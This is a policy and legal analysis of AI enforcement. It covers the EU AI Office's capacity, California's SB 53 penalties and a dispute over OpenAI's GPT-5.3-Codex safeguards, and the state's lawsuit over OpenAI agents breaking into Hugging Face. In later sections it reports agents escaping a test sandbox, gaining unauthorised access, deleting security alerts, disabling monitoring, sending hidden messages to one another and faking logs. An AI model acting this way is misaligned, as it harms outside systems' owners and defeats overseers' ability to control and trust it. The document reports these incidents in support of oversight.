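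Private tests matter because a developer can train a model on a public benchmark, by accident or on purpose, and the score is then a poor measure of what the model can do. But they are harder to defend in a dispute. A company facing an order under Article 93 would ask how the Office chose its threshold and whether the test resembles any real danger, and the Office could not answer fully without revealing the test. The standard procedure and template should help, because they let the Office show that it treated every provider's model the same way.

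The whole tender was worth €9 million and opened in May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that bids were due by 25 August 2025 and that the Digital Europe Programme funded the tender. The first winners announced their contracts in February 2026, six months before enforcement. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) announced that the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI would lead the CBRN lot for three years, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on harmful manipulation. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* announced the consultancy's part in the sociotechnical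 lot. None of these announcements concerns cyber offence or loss of control, the two risks behind the summer's incidents.

The average lot is €1.5 million. If the CBRN lot is near that average, six organisations share about half a million euros a year, enough for some good tests but not for a large uplift study on every major release. Unlike hiring, contracting is not subject to the Commission's pay scales or citizenship rule, so the Office can use American and British specialists whom it could not employ. SecureBio, for example, had already won a contract to build biological evaluations for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to SecureBio (2026).

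Independence is also a problem with contractors. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same criteria as the scientific panel, including independence from every provider. Few people have tested frontier models, and they have often done so for the companies that make them, as Schellaert did. A provider might also object to an evaluator with a public position on enforcement. SaferAI, a partner in the CBRN consortium, was one of the organisations behind the letter to von der Leyen, and a company's lawyers would certainly raise this even though it doesn't make SaferAI's tests unreliable.

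Other public bodies play a smaller part. Virkkunen's reply to Müller mentions support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. The European Commission also lists the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of its Joint Research Centre, among the bodies around the Office, though the centre has mainly worked on the algorithms of large online platforms. The EU also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Christoph says the network works on shared evaluation methods and documentation standards. This could save the Office from designing every test itself, but another country's institute could examine a model for an EU case only if the Commission appointed it or the provider agreed.

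### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up a panel of independent experts, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454, adopted in March 2025, sets out how it works. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They come from frontier AI research, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the study of AI's effects on society. They advise on systemic risks, on which models belong in the systemic-risk category and on evaluation methods, as listed in ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They can also help national authorities with cross-border cases. Abate's post is in the Office, separate from the panel.

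Panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, in their panel work. The Office must also have procedures to prevent conflicts of interest. These rules exclude the developers' own researchers, who know the models best. They also raise the question of whether academics who depend on a developer for funding, computing power or early access to models are independent. Because independence is a requirement for membership, a provider that found an undeclared interest could use it to challenge any work that member had contributed to.

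The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert under Article 90. The panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The second ground can cover a model below the EU's compute threshold. Members can rely on their own research and on published tests. If they need information that only the provider has, the panel can ask the Commission to request it, and must explain why it is needed. The alert must identify a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

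After an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and "may" then use its powers to assess the matter. It does not have to evaluate the model or order anything, and it can also begin an evaluation on its own judgement, without an alert. An alert gives the Commission a recognised legal reason to investigate a systemic risk. It is also useful politically. If Washington complained that Brussels was harassing an American company, the Commission could point to a reasoned warning from scientists independent of both sides. A Commission that preferred to do nothing would have to justify itself to member states that knew about the warning.

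The Commission has not announced any qualified alert, even though the hacking incidents gave the panel an obvious subject within two months of its appointment. Article 90 does not require publication, so an alert could exist without the public knowing. The panel might also have decided against sending one because it was new, the Office was already in contact with both companies, and an alert about an unreleased model would have run into the dispute over whether the Act covers testing. The panel also depends on information from outside the company. It could have learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the news, but it had little chance of noticing the earlier one at RubyGems.

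### Is the Office too small?

Pour Demain has given the most widely repeated estimate of how many staff the Office needs. According to Christoph, its report found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the coming enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not give the calculation behind the number, so it is best treated as an informed judgement. AI Founders's *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. The researcher in the Dagens PS article thinks the work will probably need more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

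These estimates are close to each other, but most come from a small circle of organisations that want strict enforcement, so they don't independently confirm one another. The size of the shortfall also depends on whom one counts. A staff of 160 would be more than four times the 37 people in the safety unit, but only a little more than double the 71 in both enforcement units. The second comparison seems fairer to me for judging the capacity to bring cases, which need lawyers as well as engineers, but the first is the better guide to the capacity to test models.

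The usual comparison is with the UK's AISI, which had about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. If most of the Commission's 40 or so safety staff are technical, AISI had at least twice as many technical staff a year before the EU's powers began. AISI's staff do not have to write requests for information, answer a provider's lawyers or prepare a case for the Court of Justice, so the gap in time spent on testing is probably wider than the gap in headcount. AISI can also hire people of nearly any nationality and pay above normal civil service rates. The EU has a legal right of access, which AISI lacks, but that right is less useful if few people are free to use it.

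The Commission's reply, as far as it has given one, is Virkkunen's answer to Müller that the Office has more than 140 staff, the safety unit is mostly technical, ENISA helps, and from August 2026 providers must hand over information and, where necessary, give access to models. The last point has some force because the Act makes developers evaluate their own models. The Office mainly has to judge whether they did this properly, which takes fewer people than repeating the work. Delescluse has also said that the Commission has ways to make companies use state-of-the-art methods. But the Office must be able to recognise a poor evaluation that a company presents as a good one, and sometimes it can only do so by running the test again.

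The August letters put questions on safety to about 10 companies, so a unit of 37 has fewer than four people per company. It has about seven for each of the five risk areas in the tender, before subtracting staff for management, international work or the code of practice. With outside help, the unit could run one or two serious evaluations at a time, but it could hardly examine each new model as it comes out.

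With so few people, the choice of cases matters a great deal. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, warns in Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. Touzet instead advises concentrating on the most capable models. Both have a reasonable case, and a unit of 160 could more easily follow both.

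### Complaints and whistleblowers

A small regulator depends on other people to tell it where to look, and the Office has three channels for this. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* sets out who can use each:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the Office's authority, but not the duties of model providers | No |
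| Downstream complaint | Companies that build on another company's model | The duties of model providers | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Models, and systems the Office supervises | Yes |

The general complaint tool therefore adds little to the supervision of frontier models. Members of the public cannot use it to report that they think a developer has ignored a systemic risk. Downstream companies must submit a reasoned case with whatever evidence they have. They see a model only through the access they pay for, and they may hesitate to sign a complaint against a supplier they depend on.

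The whistleblower tool is the only one likely to give the Office information from inside a laboratory. Employees and contractors can write to a secure inbox in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. An anonymous message would seldom prove a breach on its own, but the Office could learn from it which document to request. A misleading answer is hard to prove when the request was general. If the Office asks for a particular test report from a particular week, a company that leaves it out will find the omission much harder to explain.

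Whether people will use the whistleblower tool is uncertain. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of it, but many of the engineers with relevant knowledge work in California, where an EU directive gives them little practical help against an American employer. Anonymity may not protect them either if only a few people knew about the incident they report.

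## SB 53's million-dollar penalty and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In California, where many of those engineers work, the penalty for breaking SB 53 is in section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which is only two sentences long in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

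- fails to publish or send in a required document, or produces one that doesn't comply with the law
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

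The state has to learn of an incident before it can prove that a company failed to report it. False statements are even harder to punish, because the law exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The clause on breaching a framework has no such exemption and does not require proof of intent, so on paper an honest mistake is enough for a violation. The state still has to establish what the framework required.

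### What the clause leaves open

The clause does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a developer releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires and keeps it on the market for 100 days. The ceiling is $1 million if the release counts as one violation, but $100 million if each day counts as a separate one. Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the total could depend on how long the breach lasted, but the clause mentions only severity, which it does not define.

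The attorney general could also argue that one release broke the law in several ways. A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, including the steps it took to fulfil its framework. A company that skipped a safeguard and reported that it had complied might have breached its framework, published a defective report and made a false statement. The maximum penalty would then be $3 million, unless a court treated all three as one violation.

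Section 22757.15 provides only for monetary penalties. It does not let the attorney general stop a release, withdraw a model or require the developer to add a missing safeguard. A company that has paid the penalty could keep the model on sale, although continuing the breach might count as a new violation. An injunction would have to be sought under another law, such as the UCL.

### How the ceiling fell from $10 million

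SB 53 replaced a much harsher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction. Penalties would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. Because the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have started at about $10 million and risen with the cost of training.

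In early July 2025 the text of SB 53 still had blanks where the amounts should have been. The committee that handled the bill then proposed a scale of penalties, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. By the time of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the scale had gone, along with several other provisions:

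| | Committee's text, July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation, no danger | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |
| Knowing violation without danger, or unknowing violation with danger | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |
| Knowing violation with danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $10 million for each repeat | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |
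| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| What the safety plan must contain | A description "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |

The September analysis correctly describes the change as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, but the higher figure applied only to a company that knowingly created a danger for at least the second time. The ceiling for a first knowing offence did not change, and the ceiling for a harmless mistake rose a hundredfold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the state could now demand $1 million for a "paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Since the amount depends on severity, a late report should cost far less than that. The more serious loss for the state is that the ceiling no longer rises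 for repeat offenders. New York's legislature kept a higher ceiling for them in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in 2025, with a maximum of $10 million for a first breach and $30 million for a repeat.

Moving the incident reports to Cal OES may matter more than the size of the penalty, because the attorney general, the only office that can sue, no longer receives them directly and depends on Cal OES to share them. The committee had reasonably asked in July whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. Whistleblower reports still go to the attorney general, but the final text no longer protects contractors who make them, which leaves out the outside testers whom developers hire to look for dangerous behaviour.

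The legislature also narrowed what developers have to report. The July text covered a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, even if nobody was hurt. Under that wording, the state could have argued that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The July text also required developers to report when a model reached one of their own danger thresholds for the first time, a duty that might have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex within weeks of the law taking effect.

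### The Midas Project's allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long computer tasks, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to assess its models and which sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level in cybersecurity could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

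Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, designed to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. The cyber safeguards described in the system card instead address misuse by people, and include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, tracking suspicious accounts and checking some users' identities.

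OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It did not claim to have the additional safeguards, but said that the framework required them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had used the system card to clarify the wording.

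### Testing the two readings

The framework's structure favours the Midas Project. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the OpenAI post that introduced the current version, says that capability levels "map to specific operational commitments". Long-range autonomy has no such levels. The framework lists it among the "Research Categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. On OpenAI's reading, a firm commitment at the High level depended on a capability that the company had not yet worked out how to measure. A careful drafter would have stated that condition openly, and OpenAI would then not have needed to explain its intention on the day of the release.

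OpenAI's reading makes practical sense. The system card describes the most serious cyber threats as sustained campaigns, and a model that can't stay on task for more than an hour could hardly run one on its own. Safeguards against a rogue model are also most useful when the model can act alone for a long time. These points help explain why OpenAI might have wanted the condition, but they are weaker evidence that the framework contained it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said he saw no ambiguity after reading the documents.

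Even on OpenAI's reading, its defence holds only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to assess the ability. Outside testing supports OpenAI's position. The security company Irregular gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and it solved none of them.

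The results of OpenAI's own simulated network attacks suggest otherwise. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, and the system card describes the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off too many security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then finished the attack. The model was not disobeying the testers, who had told it to attack, but safeguards against a rogue model are meant to contain this kind of skill. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

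Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found strong sabotage skills in GPT-5.3-Codex. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo counted the best of ten attempts at each task, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.75. Apollo rarely saw GPT-5.3-Codex deceive anyone, but cautioned that gains like these could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI made that kind of argument in its answer to the Midas Project.

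OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It could not rule out that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, so it applied safeguards as a precaution. It also could not measure long-range autonomy definitively, but it concluded that the model lacked the ability and did not apply the related safeguards. The Midas Project has the better reading of the framework and a reasonable case on the facts, though a court could still accept that the wording was unclear.

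The amount of technical work the state would have to do depends on which reading applies. If the High level alone triggers the safeguards, the attorney general needs only OpenAI's own classification of the model and proof that the safeguards were missing. If long-range autonomy is also required, the state has to prove the model had an ability its developer says nobody can yet measure definitively. California would need expert witnesses and probably its own tests, but SB 53 gives the attorney general no right to test a model.

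OpenAI might also have argued that it classified the model as High only as a precaution, so the commitments attached to that level never legally applied. The system card weakens this argument, since OpenAI called the High safeguards "a necessary precaution" and said it was activating them. But a penalty based on a cautious classification would give other developers a reason to be less cautious when a test result is borderline.

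### What the attorney general did

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" and could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has taken no public action on the allegation since. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but that case concerned Hugging Face and relied on nuisance and unfair competition law. The office may be investigating GPT-5.3-Codex, but if so it has kept the inquiry confidential for more than nine months.

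A prosecutor might understandably hesitate to bring this case. A first case under a new law sets a precedent, and this one could easily have become a dispute over the meaning of a single phrase, fought with expert testimony, for perhaps $1 million. Winning would still have had some value, because the court would have decided how to read an unclear framework and how to count violations. But after a loss, developers would have learned that an unclear framework can protect them from penalties.

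The state's difficulty lay in proving the alleged breach, not detecting it. The Midas Project made its allegation within five days of the release, using documents that OpenAI had to publish or had already published voluntarily. In this respect SB 53 worked as the legislature intended, since an outside group could compare a company's promise with its conduct.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, The Midas Project has also claimed that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have broken California law by failing to publish a transparency report. This kind of case would be a better first test of the penalty clause, because whether a report exists hardly depends on how anyone interprets a framework.

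### A standard that the defendant wrote

OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. It wrote the framework as a voluntary policy, and companies usually want such policies to leave them room for judgement. The law then made departures from it punishable without requiring OpenAI to rewrite it in enforceable terms. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

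That arrangement rewards vagueness. A developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" gives the attorney general almost nothing to prove, while one that promises a particular control at a particular threshold can be shown to have broken its promise if the control is missing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework demands and which it merely allows or encourages. The Midas Project's allegation assumes that at least one provision is a firm commitment. If Coggins and colleagues are right, OpenAI could answer many other allegations in the same way.

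The attorney general could in principle challenge the vagueness itself, because the clause also penalizes a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document. But the final law only requires a developer to describe how it approaches each topic, so a short, general description probably satisfies it. The July text would have been more useful because it would have required specific detail and made auditors list every place where the plan was too unclear to judge compliance. An auditor would presumably have flagged the sentence about High cyber capability, although not before 2030.

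A developer can also change the standard it is held to by revising its framework, though it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. If OpenAI had published the condition about long-range autonomy a week earlier, with a paragraph of reasons, the allegation would have had little basis. The public would still have seen OpenAI weaken its commitment, and journalists and legislators could have reacted, but that is much weaker than a safety requirement.

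### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation as well. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from circumventing the company's own controls.

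Accounts differ on how far OpenAI had changed its position. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to fit with federal and international ones, but did not name SB 53. It therefore describes a change of emphasis, while Constantin describes a reversal. Even so, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued at the time that a company complying with federal or international rules should not have to follow California's, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

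The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face incident, and an amendment using it would close the gap that left OpenAI's break-in outside the law's reporting rules. It would also add something SB 53 largely lacks, a duty set by the legislature rather than by the developer's own plan. A company accused of failing to monitor a model in training could not use an unclear framework as a defence. Such safeguards are expensive, as Fortune (2026) notes, and OpenAI had already done substantial engineering work to strengthen its own, so a legal requirement would cost it less than competitors that had not yet started. That may be part of OpenAI's motive, but the monitoring would still be just as useful.

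As reported, the request did not seek to change the $1 million ceiling or the attorney general's exclusive right to sue. Section 22757.15 penalizes only the four listed failures, so the legislature would have to add monitoring to that list, or require it in every framework, before a company could owe a penalty for neglecting it.

The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no amendment to SB 53 is known to have followed. In September OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. They dealt with independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats. As the article describes them, none would raise the penalty for a developer that breaks its own framework.

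## California v. OpenAI: suing under general consumer and nuisance law

Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He sued under the UCL and public nuisance law, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to any business in California. MLex reported that his office had earlier issued legal advice naming the UCL among the decades-old statutes it planned to apply to AI.

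In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which it can issue without a judge's approval. Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, dates its announcement to 1 October, which is why some accounts put the subpoena in October. Bonta said the subpoena contained "additional questions" about cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), so the inquiry already went beyond Hugging Face.

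Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the head of the organisation; OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls; and 100 "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had ruled on his allegations by then.

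### What the state alleges and what OpenAI admits

California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could hack and behave unpredictably, but tested them in an environment they could escape. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company did this to measure the models' abilities accurately. That was not careless in itself, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. Bonta's lawyers object mainly to the weak containment and monitoring around the test. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

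They also allege that agents got into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health data. IBTimes UK reports that one of these incidents involved non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Another group of agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes it sound as though there were 80 attacks. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of the 80 may have harmed no one outside the company.

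Much of the dispute is therefore about what OpenAI knew and said, and less about whether the break-in happened:

| Allegation | What OpenAI has said | What the state still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face | Announced it in July | Little, apart from details of scale |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Told the state so, according to the complaint | What happened each time and who was affected |
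| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier warning signs | Acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May | Who knew, when, and what they did about it |
| Agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Reported it in October | That earlier assurances about monitoring were misleading |
| Its statements about safe testing misled the public | Says it has been transparent since the incident | What each statement said, and whether it was likely to deceive people |

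The third row could decide how serious the case is, but there is little public evidence on it. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so their report can't show what OpenAI's managers knew in May. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure.

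OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab shares, and it defends what it has done since July. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which the state denies.

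The point about other labs has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems and Bonta has not sued either. But the same point may help the state show that the attack was foreseeable. If every major lab knew that agents might break out, OpenAI should have expected its own to try. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that "one of the topics I was focused on" there was models hacking through the infrastructure around them to reach a goal.

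### Unfair competition

The UCL forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. An "unlawful" practice breaks some other law. A "fraudulent" practice is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a customer relied on what it said. "Unfair" is the vaguest category, and courts have used several tests for it, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

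According to IBTimes UK, the state mainly argues under this law that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state's more conventional argument is that these assurances misled customers because the company was breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI could reply that people pay for ChatGPT to get a useful chatbot, and that statements about its research environment did not affect their choice. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) weakens this reply. In that case, California's Supreme Court allowed a UCL suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Those conditions did not change the shoes, but the court accepted that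 a company can mislead buyers about how it operates.

The unauthorised-access argument raises a harder question about intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that had done the same thing would probably have committed a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But computer-crime laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. The state can avoid this difficulty by calling the conduct unfair, which does not require proof that anyone committed a crime. It still has to convince a judge that running the tests with so little containment was unreasonable.

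### Public nuisance

California law treats something as a nuisance if it harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and as a public nuisance if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Cities and counties have traditionally used the claim against polluters and owners of dangerous buildings. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so the court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

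Public nuisance claims have worked against large companies before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three paint manufacturers responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to remove the hazard, and later settled for $305 million. The state's emphasis on what OpenAI "knowingly" did fits that precedent.

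Lead paint stays on a wall until somebody removes it, but the intrusion at Hugging Face ended in July. OpenAI will probably say that it has since fixed its test environments, so a court has nothing left to abate. The state answers that the danger continues because the testing continues, and its best evidence of a pattern is the 80 losses of control. A judge might still hesitate to call the risk of a future escape a nuisance, particularly if the public has suffered little of the harm so far. The nuisance claim therefore seems weaker than the misleading-statements claim, though it is a better description of the danger.

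### Injunctions and profits

The state is seeking an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, repayment of money that customers lost, disgorgement of profits and civil penalties. The injunction would matter most for safety, because a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor its agents or report escapes to the state. Such an order could cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Bonta cannot obtain one under SB 53, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models in testing.

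An injunction would have to be specific enough for a judge to enforce. State courts have no AI engineers of their own, so the parties would probably have to propose the details, or the judge could appoint an outside monitor. If OpenAI intentionally broke a UCL injunction, it would owe up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach would count as a separate violation. That is a small sum for a company of its size, but a judge can also punish disobedience as contempt of court.

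Disgorgement would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that a private plaintiff could not get this remedy under the UCL beyond money the company owed to the plaintiff, but since 2024 a separate statute has let the attorney general seek it. The amount would be difficult to calculate because OpenAI earned nothing directly from a test that went wrong. The state would have to show which sales resulted from the company's safety assurances, or how much the company saved by spending too little on containment.

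### How courts count violations

The UCL's civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, and the state asks for that amount from each defendant. This is one four-hundredth of the ceiling in SB 53. However, the UCL does not define a single violation, and the courts have chosen different units for different kinds of misconduct:

- In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales under a sister statute, the California Supreme Court counted each customer who had heard a false statement as one violation, however many false statements that customer had heard.
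- In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeal court upheld about $6.8 million in penalties for misleading price comparisons on a shopping website. The trial judge had counted the days on which the practice continued.
- In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the trial judge counted individual marketing communications about pelvic mesh implants. He found about 275,000 violations of the UCL and its sister statute on false advertising, and charged $1,250 for each, or about $344 million. The appeal court cut the total to about $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff told doctors in conversation.

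The Johnson & Johnson reduction illustrates how much the penalty depends on evidence. The company lost on the main question, but the state could not collect penalties for conversations it had no record of.

The choice of unit matters at least as much for OpenAI. The table below assumes that the state wins, both named defendants pay the maximum and the judge uses a single unit. The count of hacking actions comes from a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The counts of days and people are purely illustrative.

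| Unit | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each day of a misleading statement, for a year | 365 | about $1.8 million |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hacking action on the internet | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each person misled | 1 million | $5 billion |

Courts have usually counted violations by the number of people a company deceived or the number of times it deceived them, so counting each of an agent's actions would be new. If the state proves only the break-ins, the total penalty would probably be trivial. It could become large only if the state proves that OpenAI misled its customers and the judge counts each customer separately.

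Even then, the state would need evidence of how many people saw the statements. Few ChatGPT users read technical reports about safety tests, so a judge might count violations only by the number of people who had received a particular assurance, or by the number of days instead. The judge must also consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, and what the defendant can afford. In a UCL suit brought by the government, the judge decides all of this without a jury. A penalty in the billions is therefore very unlikely, but one in the tens of millions is possible, far more than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

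### Why the caption does not cite SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on abating public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state could still present a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. However, the accounts of the suit by CBS News, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK do not describe any such allegation.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

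This explanation is right about most of the definition. The summaries by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and in the Assembly's background paper mention only physical injury and catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face incident caused neither.

Both summaries leave out the part of the definition about a model that deceives its developer, where the evidence is less favourable to OpenAI. According to METR's report, as Mission Local describes it, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to hide their activity from the company.

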